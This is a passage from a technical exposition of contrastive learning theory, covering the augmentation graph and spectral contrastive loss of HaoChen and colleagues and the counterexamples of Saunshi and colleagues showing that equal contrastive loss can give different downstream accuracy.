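The bounds that replace conditional independence with overlapping views still require the encoder to bring the views of nearly every input close together. HaoChen and colleagues require only that the encoder minimise a contrastive loss, and they put all the structural assumptions on the data and the alterations. They treat the set of possible views as a weighted graph and show that minimising the loss finds the leading eigenvectors of that graph. They then bound the linear-probe error using two numbers that describe the graph's connections.

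### The augmentation graph

The nodes of the augmentation graph are all the views that any input in the data distribution could produce. The weight of the edge between $x$ and $x'$ is the probability that the two form a positive pair,

$$\Pr(x,x')=\mathbb E_{\bar x}\big[a(x\,|\,\bar x)\,a(x'\,|\,\bar x)\big],$$

where $a(x\,|\,\bar x)$ is the probability that the input $\bar x$ yields the view $x$. The weights at a node add up to $\Pr(x)$, the probability of that view. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have an edge of almost zero weight, because hardly any photograph yields both. Two French bulldogs in different poses have almost no direct edge either. But the population contains all the bulldogs in between, and Haochen argues that a sequence of them joins the two, with a fairly probable edge at every step.

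The weights matter because views can overlap to different degrees. Haochen notes that Gaussian blur technically connects every image to every other, mostly with tiny probabilities. Zhang and colleagues draw an edge wherever two inputs share even one view, so their definition would link cats directly to dogs under such a blur. In the weighted graph, those edges have almost no weight.

Return to the two cats and two dogs of the earlier example, and suppose that their views now overlap. There are four possible views, one typical of each photograph. A photograph yields its own typical view with probability 0.6, its classmate's with probability 0.36, and each of the other two with probability 0.02. The normalised adjacency matrix $A$ divides each weight by $\sqrt{\Pr(x)\Pr(x')}$, which is $1/4$ here:

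$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.490&0.433&0.038&0.038\\0.433&0.490&0.038&0.038\\0.038&0.038&0.490&0.433\\0.038&0.038&0.433&0.490\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry for the two cats, for example, is $0.6\times0.36+0.36\times0.6+2\times0.02^2=0.433$, with one product for each photograph that could have produced the pair.

This matrix has four eigenvectors. The constant vector has eigenvalue 1. The class direction, which is positive on the cats and negative on the dogs, has eigenvalue 0.846. Two within-class directions, one contrasting the two cats and the other the two dogs, each have eigenvalue 0.058.

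### The matrix as an operator on features

A feature is a function $g$ that gives each view a number. The two-view operator $T$ sends $g$ to its expected value on the other view of the pair:

$$(Tg)(x)=\mathbb E\,[g(x^+)\,|\,x]=\sum_{x'}\frac{\Pr(x,x')}{\Pr(x)}\,g(x').$$

To compare $T$ with $A$, set $v(x)=\sqrt{\Pr(x)}\,g(x)$. Then

$$(Av)(x)=\sum_{x'}\frac{\Pr(x,x')}{\sqrt{\Pr(x)\Pr(x')}}\sqrt{\Pr(x')}\,g(x')=\sqrt{\Pr(x)}\,(Tg)(x).$$

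So if $Tg=\gamma g$, then $Av=\gamma v$. The two have the same eigenvalues, and each eigenvector of $A$ is an eigenfunction of $T$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\Pr(x)}$. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022) work with the operator directly in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*. They show that an eigenfunction scaled to $\mathbb E\,[g(x)^2]=1$ satisfies

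$$\mathbb E\,\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]=2-2\gamma.$$

An eigenvalue near 1 therefore belongs to a feature that barely changes between two views of the same input. In the example, let $g$ be $+1$ on the cats' views and $-1$ on the dogs'. The two views of a pair come from different classes with probability 0.077, in which case their squared difference is 4, so the average squared difference is 0.307. This equals $2-2\times0.846$, up to rounding.

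The two views of a pair are independent draws from the same input, so each entry of $A$ is an inner product between two vectors with one coordinate per input. $A$ therefore has no negative eigenvalues.

### Deriving the loss

The leading $d$ eigenvectors would make a good representation, since they are the most stable features. By the Eckart–Young theorem, a matrix $F$ with $d$ columns that minimises $\|A-FF^\top\|^2$, the sum of squared entries of the difference, contains these eigenvectors up to scaling and rotation. But $F$ has one row per view, and there are $256^{3072}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits. HaoChen and colleagues therefore let a neural network compute the rows. They write the row for view $x$ as $\sqrt{\Pr(x)}\,f(x)$ and expand the square:

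$$\|A-FF^\top\|^2=\sum_{x,x'}\left[\frac{\Pr(x,x')^2}{\Pr(x)\Pr(x')}-2\Pr(x,x')\,f(x)^\top f(x')+\Pr(x)\Pr(x')\big(f(x)^\top f(x')\big)^2\right].$$

The first term does not depend on $f$. In the middle term, $\Pr(x,x')$ is the probability of drawing $x$ and $x'$ as a positive pair, so the sum is an expectation over positive pairs. In the last term, $\Pr(x)\Pr(x')$ is the probability of drawing them independently, so the sum is an expectation over negatives. What remains is the spectral contrastive loss:

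$$\mathcal L_{\text{spec}}(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\,[f(x)^\top f(x^+)]+\mathbb E\,\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

The loss expresses a sum over the whole graph as two averages that can be estimated from a training batch. Like InfoNCE, it rewards similarity between positive pairs, but it penalises the average squared similarity to negatives, whereas InfoNCE uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

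The minimum loss is minus the sum of the squares of the $d$ largest eigenvalues. For the cats and dogs with $d=2$, it is $-(1+0.846^2)=-1.72$. One encoder that reaches this minimum sends the cats' views to $(1,\,0.92)$ and the dogs' to $(1,\,-0.92)$, so a linear probe can separate the two classes by the sign of the second coordinate. Complete collapse gives a higher loss, at best $-1$ for a constant encoder.

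### Two assumptions and a theorem

The first assumption is the earlier condition that the class can be predicted from a view with error probability at most $\alpha$. In the example, a classifier that labels the cats' typical views as cats and the dogs' typical views as dogs is wrong 4% of the time, so $\alpha=0.04$.

The second assumption limits how many weakly connected parts the graph has. The conductance of a set $S$ of views is

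$$\phi(S)=\frac{\sum_{x\in S,\;x'\notin S}\Pr(x,x')}{\sum_{x\in S}\Pr(x)},$$

the probability that the other view of a pair lies outside $S$ when one view lies inside. HaoChen and colleagues then look for the split of the graph into $i$ parts that breaks the fewest connections:

$$\rho_i=\min_{S_1,\dots,S_i}\;\max_{j}\;\phi(S_j).$$

This number never falls as $i$ grows, because merging two parts of a split cannot raise the largest conductance. In the example, the best split into two parts separates cats from dogs and gives $\rho_2=0.077$. Any split into three parts must leave at least one view in a part by itself, which gives $\rho_3=0.51$. The assumption is that $\rho_{M+1}\ge\rho$ for some number of groups $M$. The groups might be dog and cat breeds, with a downstream task of only telling dogs from cats.

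The theorem concerns an encoder $f^*$ that minimises the population spectral contrastive loss. If the network can represent such a minimiser and $d\ge 2C$, then

$$\mathcal E(f^*)\le\tilde O\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}^{2}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides a constant and a factor of $\log d$. Leaving those out, $\alpha=0.0001$ and $\rho=0.1$ give an error of 1%, while $\alpha=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$ give 100%, which is vacuous.

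The index $\lfloor d/2\rfloor$ matters as much as $\alpha$. Splitting the data by class breaks few connections, so $\rho_C$ is close to zero whenever the first assumption holds well. With ten balanced classes and $\alpha=0.0001$, $\rho_{10}$ is at most about 0.002, and at $d=20$ the bound is at least 25. The bound is useful only when $d/2$ exceeds the number of groups $M$, so that any split into $\lfloor d/2\rfloor$ parts must divide a well-connected group. Nobody knows $M$ for a real collection of photographs.

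These assumptions relax the conditional independence that Arora and colleagues required. HaoChen and colleagues explain the link with a random walk, in which each step replaces the current view with the other view of a positive pair. Under conditional independence, a single step removes all information about the starting view except its class. Here it is roughly enough that a walk of some length $t$ removes nearly all of that information without moving into another class. In the example, the correlation between a feature's value at the start and $t$ steps later is $\gamma^t$. After two steps, it is 0.003 for the within-class directions and 0.72 for the class direction.

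HaoChen and colleagues also prove that both assumptions hold in one case. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of radius about 1 in a hidden space of dimension $d_0$. A generator maps this space to inputs of dimension $p$ and changes distances by a factor of at most $\kappa$. The alteration adds Gaussian noise of total size about $\sigma$. Both assumptions hold even when the class centres are as close as $\kappa\sqrt{\log p/d_0}$, up to a constant. For $\kappa=1$, $d_0=1{,}000$ and $p=10{,}000$ this is about 0.1, while two members of the same class are typically 1.4 apart, so grouping points by distance would fail.

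In this case $\alpha$ is at most one over a polynomial in $p$, and $\rho_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ is at least of order $\sigma/(\kappa\sqrt p)$ once $d\ge2C+2$. The error bound is small even when the noise is much smaller than the spread of the data. More noise raises $\rho$ and tightens the bound, until the noise begins to blur the classes together and raises $\alpha$ too. For photographs, HaoChen and colleagues argue for the two assumptions, but their experiments measure accuracy, not $\alpha$ or $\rho$.

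### Why the probe succeeds

The proof shows that the class labels are themselves stable features, and that stable features are nearly linear combinations of the leading eigenfunctions.

Let $\hat y(x)$ be the class that the classifier from the first assumption assigns to the view $x$. The two views of a pair can receive different classes only if at least one of them is wrong about the input's label, so this happens with probability at most $2\alpha$. For each class $c$, let $g_c(x)$ be 1 if $\hat y(x)=c$ and 0 otherwise. Expand this indicator in the eigenfunctions, $g_c=\sum_i b_{ci}\,g_i$. The identity for a single eigenfunction extends to sums, which gives

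$$\sum_{c}\sum_i(1-\gamma_i)\,b_{ci}^2=\tfrac12\sum_c\mathbb E\,\big[(g_c(x)-g_c(x^+))^2\big]=\Pr\big(\hat y(x)\ne\hat y(x^+)\big)\le2\alpha.$$

Every eigenfunction beyond the $d$-th has $1-\gamma_i\ge1-\gamma_{d+1}$, so the squared coefficients of the class indicators on these eigenfunctions add up to at most $2\alpha/(1-\gamma_{d+1})$. This sum is the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of the class indicators from the first $d$ eigenfunctions.

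A view on which the linear prediction picks the wrong class contributes at least $\tfrac12$ to the squared error, so the probe disagrees with $\hat y$ on a fraction of at most $4\alpha/(1-\gamma_{d+1})$ of the views. Allowing for the errors of $\hat y$ itself adds $\alpha$. The most frequent prediction for an input can be wrong only if at least half of its views are misclassified, which at most doubles the total. Altogether,

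$$\mathcal E(f^*)\le\frac{10\,\alpha}{1-\gamma_{d+1}}.$$

The last step replaces the eigenvalue with conductance. A higher-order version of Cheeger's inequality, a classical result on graphs, implies that $1-\gamma_{d+1}$ is at least of order $\rho_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}^2/\log d$. This step introduces both the halved index and the square. HaoChen and colleagues show that any fixed fraction of $d$ can replace the half.

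The bound needs the square because some features change gradually. Take a ring of 100 equally likely views, in which the other view of a pair is the same view half the time and each neighbour a quarter of the time. Cutting the ring into halves gives a conductance of 0.01. But a feature that varies smoothly around the ring has $1-\gamma_2\approx0.001$, about a tenth of the conductance, so a bound that assumed $1-\gamma$ to be as large as the conductance would be wrong here.

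The sum of squared differences across edges has a longer history in semi-supervised learning, where researchers add it to the loss on labelled data to smooth predictions on unlabelled data. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) uses the augmentation graph in that setting.

### When the loss keeps the wrong directions

With weaker alterations of the cat and dog photographs, each photograph yields its own typical view with probability 0.96, its classmate's with probability 0, and each of the other two, as before, with probability 0.02. A view is as informative about the class as it was, so $\alpha$ is still 0.04. The class direction also keeps its eigenvalue of 0.846. But views of the two cats now hardly ever form a pair, and the eigenvalues of the within-class directions rise from 0.058 to 0.922.

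| | Strong alterations | Weak alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Own view, classmate's view, each other view | 0.6, 0.36, 0.02 | 0.96, 0, 0.02 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Eigenvalue of the class direction | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Eigenvalue of the within-class directions | 0.058 | 0.922 |
| $\rho_2$ | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| $\rho_3$ | 0.51 | 0.078 |
| Lowest loss at $d=2$ | −1.72 | −1.85 |
| Probe error at $d=2$ | 0 | 25% or 50% |

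With $d=2$, the lowest-loss encoder now uses its second coordinate for a within-class direction. This coordinate is $s$ on one cat and $-s$ on the other, and $t$ and $-t$ on the two dogs. No threshold separates $\pm s$ from $\pm t$, so the probe gets at least one photograph wrong, and two if $s$ and $t$ have the same size. An encoder that marks the class exists, but its loss is higher, at $-1.72$ against $-1.85$. Even $d=3$ is not enough, because the cats then sit at opposite ends of one axis and the dogs at opposite ends of another, and no straight line separates the two pairs.

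The weak alterations give a lower loss but a worse representation, so comparing losses does not show which alterations are better. They also change the sparsest split of the graph, which now puts one cat and one dog in each part, because each photograph is more closely linked to every photograph of the other class than to the other photograph of its own class.

The example shows the mechanism, but it does not meet the theorem's condition that $d\ge4$ for two classes. With only four views, $d=4$ keeps every eigenvector, and the probe is perfect under either set of alterations. The theorem's bound is still vacuous there, since $\alpha/\rho_2^2$ is 6.8 under strong alterations because $\rho_2$ measures the split into classes. The eigenvalue form of the bound does not require $d\ge4$. At $d=2$ it gives 0.42 for strong alterations, slightly better than guessing, and 5.1 for weak ones.

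### The population graph and the graph of a training set

The guarantee applies to the population graph, whose nodes are the views of every possible input. Two photographs in a real training set almost never share a view, so the training set's graph has almost no edges between views of different photographs, and no chain of intermediate images connects one bulldog to another. If no photographs are connected, each one forms its own group, and Saunshi and colleagues showed that in this setting a low loss guarantees nothing about labels.

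HaoChen and colleagues show that if a network of limited capacity has a low average loss on $n$ images, it also has a low population loss, and the argument on the population graph then applies. They point out that first proving the training graph resembles the population graph would need a number of images exponential in the input dimension. The network class must be small enough for the low training loss to carry over to the population, but rich enough to contain a minimiser, which the theorem assumes.

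Zhang and colleagues assume that classes are connected, which is a much stronger condition because their graph contains only the training images. But their bound holds for every encoder that keeps positive pairs close, whereas the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues requires the minimiser or something near it. Zhang and colleagues also give a spectral version of their bound, which replaces the radius of a class's graph with a quantity that shrinks as the ratio of the graph's largest eigenvalue to its second largest grows. A class whose graph has one dominant eigenvalue has short chains between its members.

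### Finite samples

The end-to-end theorem covers an encoder $\hat f$ trained on $n$ unlabelled images and a probe $\hat W$ trained on $m$ labelled examples per class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to constants,

$$\mathcal E(\hat f,\hat W)\lesssim\frac{\alpha\log d}{\rho_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}^2}+\frac{c\,d}{\Delta^2}\left(\mathcal R_{n/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\delta\right)+C\,b\sqrt{\frac{d}{mC}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{mC}}.$$

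The first term is the population bound, which does not shrink with more data. In the second, $\mathcal R_{n/2}$ is the Rademacher complexity of the network class on $n/2$ images, $c$ grows like $d^2$, and $\Delta=\gamma_{\lfloor3d/4\rfloor}-\gamma_d$ is a gap between eigenvalues. In the third, $b$ limits the size of the probe's weights and must be at least $2(d+1)/\gamma_d$. The theorem requires $d\ge4C+2$ and $d\ge2M$.

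The gap $\Delta$ appears because an encoder with a small excess loss can learn one eigenvector in place of another with a nearly equal eigenvalue. An encoder whose loss exceeds the minimum by $\varepsilon$ misses at most a share $\varepsilon/(\gamma_i-\gamma_{d+1})^2$ of the $i$-th eigenvector. Under strong alterations, the gap between the eigenvalue of the class direction and the next eigenvalue is 0.79, so an encoder with an excess loss of 0.01 misses at most 1.6% of the class direction. If the gap were 0.08, an encoder with the same excess loss could miss the class direction entirely.

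The theorem requires far more data than any real dataset contains. With ten classes, the smallest permitted dimension $d=42$, constants equal to one, and the most favourable value $\gamma_d=1$, the labelled term falls below 1 only when $m$ exceeds three million. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. The linear growth in $d$ mentioned earlier holds for a probe with weights of fixed size. In the theorem, the limit $b$ on the weights grows with $d$, so the number of labels grows like $d^3$. If $\mathcal R_n=\sqrt{R/n}$, where $R$ measures the capacity of the network, then keeping the error contribution from the unlabelled data to $\varepsilon$ requires $n$ of order $d^6R/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^4)$, and $42^6$ alone is 5.5 billion.

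Qualitatively, the theorem shows that a larger network does not need more labels, because the network's capacity appears only in the term for unlabelled data. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) gives a generalisation bound for the same loss in a simpler setting, where the encoder is a linear map of bounded size applied to fixed kernel features.

### The 2021 benchmarks and what followed

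HaoChen and colleagues trained standard image networks with the new loss and measured linear-probe accuracy. The table gives their results after 800 epochs on three small datasets and after 100 epochs on ImageNet. SimSiam is a self-distillation method without BYOL's slow target network.

| Accuracy, % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 90.6 | 63.9 | 48.1 | 66.5 |
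| SimSiam | 91.4 | 65.9 | 46.8 | 68.1 |
| Spectral contrastive loss | 92.1 | 66.2 | 49.9 | 67.0 |

On ImageNet, BYOL reached 66.5% and MoCo v2, another contrastive method, reached 67.4%. The spectral loss used batches of 384 images there, while SimCLR is known for needing large batches. The figures for the small datasets are the best of three embedding lengths. On Tiny-ImageNet after 200 epochs, accuracy ranged from 28.8% to 41.3% depending on the embedding length.

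These results show that the loss trains good networks, but they do not test the theorem, which covers the vector the loss acts on. HaoChen and colleagues applied the loss to the output of a projector, scaled to a fixed length, but used the probe on the representation before the projector. The projector's output had 1,000 dimensions on the small datasets and 8,192 on ImageNet.

The spectral loss did not displace InfoNCE. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph*, remark that practitioners seldom use it, and ask whether InfoNCE itself has a spectral interpretation. They compare two probability distributions over simplified graphs in which every node has exactly one outgoing edge. One comes from the alterations and the other from the similarities between embeddings. Minimising the cross-entropy between the two is the same as minimising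 InfoNCE. For embeddings $Z$ of unit length, this amounts to

$$\min_Z\;\operatorname{tr}\big(Z^\top L\,Z\big)+\log R(Z),$$

where $L$ is the Laplacian of the graph, so that the first term is small when linked nodes have similar embeddings, and $R(Z)$ penalises collapse. Tan and colleagues count any objective of this shape as spectral clustering, whatever the second term. The minimiser therefore need not consist of eigenvectors, and the result does not carry the probe guarantee over to InfoNCE.

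Johnson and colleagues show that the spectral loss, InfoNCE and a logistic contrastive loss all have the same ideal similarity function up to a scale factor, namely the ratio $\Pr(x,x')/(\Pr(x)\Pr(x'))$. Kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation from similarities alone, can extract the eigenfunctions of the two-view operator from this function. With InfoNCE the extraction is an extra step after training, while the spectral loss builds the truncation to $d$ directions into the encoder.

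They tested the recovery on two artificial tasks whose true eigenfunctions can be computed. In one, each input is a rectangle on a grid and a view is a point inside it. In the other, a view is a random sample of pixels from a shifted or rotated handwritten digit. With enough tuning, several losses and network forms recovered the eigenfunctions well, though the spectral loss needed extra work to keep training stable. Fixing the length of the embeddings, as HaoChen and colleagues did in their benchmarks, made the recovery worse, as did reducing the output dimension.

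The method also recovered fewer eigenfunctions as the alterations grew weaker and the digits kept more of their pixels. This happened even when Johnson and colleagues applied the extraction to the exact similarity function. They suggest that this is partly because many eigenvalues are close to 1 under weak alterations, which leaves small gaps between them.

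## The counterexample: equal contrastive loss, different downstream accuracy

The spectral theorem guarantees an accurate probe when views of different inputs overlap enough within each class. Saunshi and colleagues proved that without this overlap, a representation can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss and still be useless. They also found networks that learn good representations without overlap, so the explanation in those cases has to involve the network itself.

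### Ten useful coordinates out of fifty

In the main example, an input is a list of $p=50$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Its class is the sign of a weighted sum of the first $s=10$ coordinates. A view keeps those ten coordinates and multiplies the other forty by the same random factor $t$ between 0 and 1. This scaling changes only coordinates that are irrelevant to the class, but it preserves every sign, so a single view reveals the whole input and views of different inputs never coincide.

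Of two encoders with $d=10$, the first outputs coordinates 1 to 10 of the view, and the second outputs the signs of coordinates 11 to 20. Both give all views of an input the same representation, and both spread the inputs evenly over the same $2^{10}=1{,}024$ points. Every contrastive loss therefore has the same value for both; the spectral loss, for instance, is $-10$. A linear probe is perfect on the first encoder but at chance on the second, because coordinates 11 to 20 contain no information about the class.

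A linear encoder cannot compute a sign, so if it uses coordinate 11, its output changes with $t$ between views, and the loss penalises the change. The lowest spectral loss a linear encoder can reach using only coordinates 11 to 20 is $-5.6$, so training it favours the ten useful coordinates.

Saunshi and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 such inputs with SimCLR's loss. The encoders in the first two rows of the table exist, but training did not produce them.

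| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect encoder | 4.939 | 100 |
| Spurious encoder | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear encoder has the highest loss of the five and almost the best accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, hardly changed the loss of the two-layer network but raised its accuracy by 15 points. Saunshi and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty based on downstream accuracy, so the gain is somewhat overstated. It still shows that accuracy depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

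Inductive bias plays a different role here than in supervised learning, where it helps explain why a network that fits its training set also does well on new data. In the hypercube example, the perfect and spurious encoders have the same loss on the entire distribution, so more unlabelled data would not help choose between them.

### Shuffling the representations

The same failure occurs whenever views of different inputs never coincide. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely inputs, half of them in each of two classes. Saunshi and colleagues proved that for every encoder $f$ there is another encoder $\hat f$ with

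$$\mathcal L(\hat f)\le\mathcal L(f)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal E(\hat f)\ge\frac12-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is either the SimCLR loss or the spectral loss, and the probe acts on the average representation of an input's views. With the constants from their proof, a million inputs and $d=128$ give an error of at least 47%. For $d=2{,}048$ the figure is 38%.

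The proof first replaces each view's representation with the average representation of all views of the same input. This is possible because each view belongs to only one input. The loss is a convex function of the similarities, so by Jensen's inequality this averaging cannot increase the loss.

Each input now has a single vector, and the loss is an average over pairs of inputs, all weighted equally. Shuffling the vectors among the inputs therefore doesn't change the loss.

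The last step is to show that some shuffle makes every linear probe inaccurate. Take 100 images and $d=2$. A line through the origin can divide 100 points in the plane in at most 200 ways. Each division matches about $5\cdot10^{25}$ labellings with at most 30 mistakes, so all 200 together match at most $10^{28}$. But there are about $10^{29}$ ways to label half of the images as cats and half as dogs, so for at least nine in ten of these labellings, every line misclassifies more than 30 images. Shuffling the vectors has the same effect as shuffling the labels, so at least nine in ten shuffles are this bad. In general there are almost $2^N$ balanced labellings, while linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions produce only about $N^d$ patterns.

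Averaging does not work when embeddings must have length one, because the average of distinct unit vectors is shorter. For that case, Saunshi and colleagues assume that every image goes through the same random process, such as a random crop followed by a random colour change, as in the usual image pipelines. The new encoder gives each view of image $i$ the representation of the view of image $j$ that has the same crop and colour change. This leaves the loss unchanged, and the counting argument still applies to the average vectors.

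A bound that depends on the encoder only through its loss and dimension is therefore vacuous for disjoint views. The bound must hold for $\hat f$, so at the loss of $\hat f$ it is close to one half or higher. The original encoder $f$ has at least as high a loss, so if the bound does not decrease as the loss rises, it is also close to one half or higher for $f$, even if the probe on $f$ is perfect.

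Zhang and colleagues also give a counterexample in which an encoder achieves perfect alignment and uniformity but does no better than chance on the downstream task. Because the example depends on specially constructed positive pairs, they try to fix the problem by changing the data augmentations rather than the network. How well this works depends on how much the augmented views of different real photographs overlap.

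### Views that rarely coincide

Most alterations allow some overlap, so Saunshi and colleagues also studied views that are nearly disjoint. Let $\eta$ be the error of the best possible rule for guessing which input a view came from. When the views are disjoint, $\eta=0$. For $N$ equally likely inputs,

$$1-\gamma_{d+1}\le\frac{2\eta}{1-d/N},$$

where the left-hand side is the quantity by which the spectral theorem divides. For $d$ much smaller than $N$, it is therefore at most about twice the error of identifying the source.

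The average of the $N$ largest eigenvalues equals the success rate of guessing a view's source at random, with each input chosen in proportion to its probability given the view. That rate is at least $(1-\eta)^2$, and so at least $1-2\eta$, which means the average of $1-\gamma_i$ is at most $2\eta$. Each of the last $N-d$ terms in this average is at least $1-\gamma_{d+1}$, which gives the inequality. For the weakly altered cats and dogs of the earlier example, $\eta=0.04$ and the bound at $d=2$ is 0.16, while the true value is 0.078.

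The bound $10\alpha/(1-\gamma_{d+1})$ is then at least about $5\alpha/\eta$. Identifying the source also identifies its class, so $\alpha$ never exceeds $\eta$. When $\eta$ is small, the bound is informative only if wrong guesses about the source nearly always fall within the right class. At $\eta=0.005$ with ten classes, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0009 for the bound to beat random guessing.

The requirement on training is stricter. If an encoder's loss exceeds the minimum by $\varepsilon$, the spectral bound gains a term of order $d'\varepsilon/(\gamma_{d'}-\gamma_{d+1})^2$, where $d'$ is any number up to $d$. The gap in the denominator is also at most about $2\eta$. With $\eta=0.005$ and $d'=10$, and ignoring constants, the excess loss must be below 0.00001 for this term to be less than 1.

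### Do the views of photographs overlap?

To estimate $\eta$ for real images, Saunshi and colleagues trained a 5,000-output network for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images a view came from. On new views of the same images, the networks were right more than 99.5% of the time, even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations. They concluded that contrastive learning in practice may be closer to the disjoint case than researchers had assumed.

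The argument against the spectral bound needs an upper limit on the population's $\eta$, but the test gives only a lower limit. As HaoChen and Ma stress, the spectral theory defines its graph on the population, and 5,000 images are only a small sample of it. Adding candidates can only make the source harder to identify, so $\eta$ could be larger on the full population.

A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the images of one class form a Gaussian cloud of radius about 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and an alteration adds Gaussian noise whose total length is also about 1. Two images are typically 1.41 apart, so a view is closer to the wrong image only if the noise moves it more than 0.71 toward that image. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.03 in each direction, so this would take a deviation of 22 standard deviations. The source of a view can therefore be identified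 practically perfectly among 5,000 images, and the inequality above, applied to this sample, would put $1-\gamma_{d+1}$ near zero. In the population, however, the correlation between the two views of a pair is 0.5 in every direction, so $1-\gamma_2=0.5$ and the class is very well connected.

The calculation shows that the identification test can't determine whether views of photographs overlap. It doesn't show that they do overlap, because photographs may not behave like a Gaussian cloud.

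In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet, a convolutional network, with SimCLR's full set of alterations, but subtracted from each representation the average representation of its class before computing the loss. This removes the differences between classes that a linear probe uses. The resulting encoder had a small contrastive loss on unseen images but poor downstream accuracy. Ordinary training would never subtract class averages, since it has no labels. But if a bad encoder can have as low a loss as ordinary encoders, a bound that depends only on the loss is vacuous for the ordinary ones too, whatever the overlap.

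### Architectures that use the shortcut and architectures that ignore it

In 2022, Saunshi and colleagues compared three architectures on CIFAR-10: ResNet, Vision Transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and relates them through attention, and MLP-Mixer, which mixes information across patches with small fully connected networks. With all of SimCLR's augmentations, the three reached similar accuracy at similar loss. When they removed random cropping and then horizontal flipping, the architectures' results began to differ.

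They then made the views of different images disjoint by replacing 16 pixels in every view with a 128-bit code computed from the original image. The code hardly changes the picture, but it identifies the source exactly. ViT and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their downstream accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet did not use the code, so its loss stayed far from the minimum, but its accuracy did not drop.

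The objection about 5,000 images does not apply here, because the code makes the views of any two images disjoint in the population as well. The spectral theorem therefore does not guarantee the ResNet's success. The failure of the other two is less puzzling, since the theory guarantees nothing for disjoint views.

Text gave similar results. Saunshi and colleagues trained three encoders on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The encoders were a bag-of-words model, which averages one learned vector per word; a GRU, a recurrent network that reads the words in order; and a transformer. The bag-of-words model reached about 90% accuracy under all four kinds of alteration they tried, although its contrastive loss was somewhat higher than the others'.

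The more flexible models were less reliable. When a view was the article with 30% of its words removed, the transformer reached a very low loss but failed to classify the topics. Shuffling the remaining words too helped but did not close the gap. When a view was either the first or the second half of the article, the GRU failed too. Both models did well once the full article was added as a third possible view. Saunshi and colleagues find this surprising, because adding the unaltered text can only make views of different articles less likely to coincide.

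They also trained encoders with $d=2$ to look at the representations directly. Under word removal, the transformer mapped the views of an article to almost the same point, but the points had the same distribution for all four topics. This is the kind of encoder constructed in the shuffling argument. The bag-of-words model's representations varied more across views, but the topics occupied roughly different quarters of the circle.

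### A bound for linear encoders

Saunshi and colleagues obtained a guarantee that depends on the architecture by restricting the encoder to $f(x)=B\,\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and training chooses only the matrix $B$. The spectral loss then factorises a smaller matrix, so training approximates only the part of the normalised adjacency matrix $A$ that the features can express. The relevant eigenvalues, $\gamma_i^\phi$, measure how stable these features are across views, and directions that no encoder in the class can compute are excluded.

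For every $d'\le d$, the bound is

$$\mathcal E(f)\le\frac{4\big(2\Delta+\sqrt{R}\big)}{1-\gamma^\phi_{d'+1}}+\frac{2d'\varepsilon}{\gamma^\phi_{d'}\big(\gamma^\phi_{d'}-\gamma^\phi_{d+1}\big)^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the probability that some rule for labelling views disagrees with the true class, and $R$ is the squared error of the best linear function of $\phi$ in reproducing this rule. The bound holds for the best choice of rule. The excess loss $\varepsilon$ is relative to the best encoder of the form $B\phi$, whose loss may be far from the overall minimum. This is the main difference from the spectral theorem. If $\phi$ is rich enough to express every function, $R$ is zero and the bound becomes the spectral one.

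In the hypercube example, let $\phi(x)=x$. Two views of an input agree exactly on the first ten coordinates, so those eigenvalues are 1. For the other forty, the eigenvalue is $(\mathbb E\,t)^2/\mathbb E\,t^2=\tfrac14/\tfrac13=0.75$. If the class is just the first coordinate, $\Delta$ and $R$ are both zero, and with $d'=10$ the bound is

$$\mathcal E(f)\le\frac{2\cdot10\cdot\varepsilon}{(1-0.75)^2}=320\,\varepsilon.$$

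A linear encoder that minimises the loss within its class therefore has no downstream error, even though the views are disjoint and every bound based only on the loss is vacuous.

The theorem covers the task in the table less well, because the class is the sign of a weighted sum of ten coordinates and a linear function cannot reproduce a sign exactly. If many coordinates contribute, $R$ is about 0.36 and the first term of the bound is about 10. The linear encoder still succeeds on this task because it keeps the ten coordinates, so the probe can compute the weighted sum.

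### Groups that the network cannot split

HaoChen and Ma extended the idea to nonlinear networks. Their theory divides the views into $M$ groups such that the two views of a pair belong to different groups with only a small probability $\omega$. A group may consist of many disconnected pieces, provided that no function the network can compute separates them cleanly.

To make this precise, they define, for a group $S$ and a function $g$,

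$$Q_S(g)=\frac{\mathbb E\,\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\,\big[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\big]},$$

where all views lie in $S$, $x$ and $x^+$ form a positive pair, and $x$ and $x'$ are independent. A small value means that $g$ separates parts of $S$ while staying stable across views. The assumption is that $Q_S(g)\ge\beta$ for every group and for every $g$ that is a linear function of some encoder in the class. The network must also be able to mark the groups, meaning that some encoder outputs 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere for all views in group $i$.

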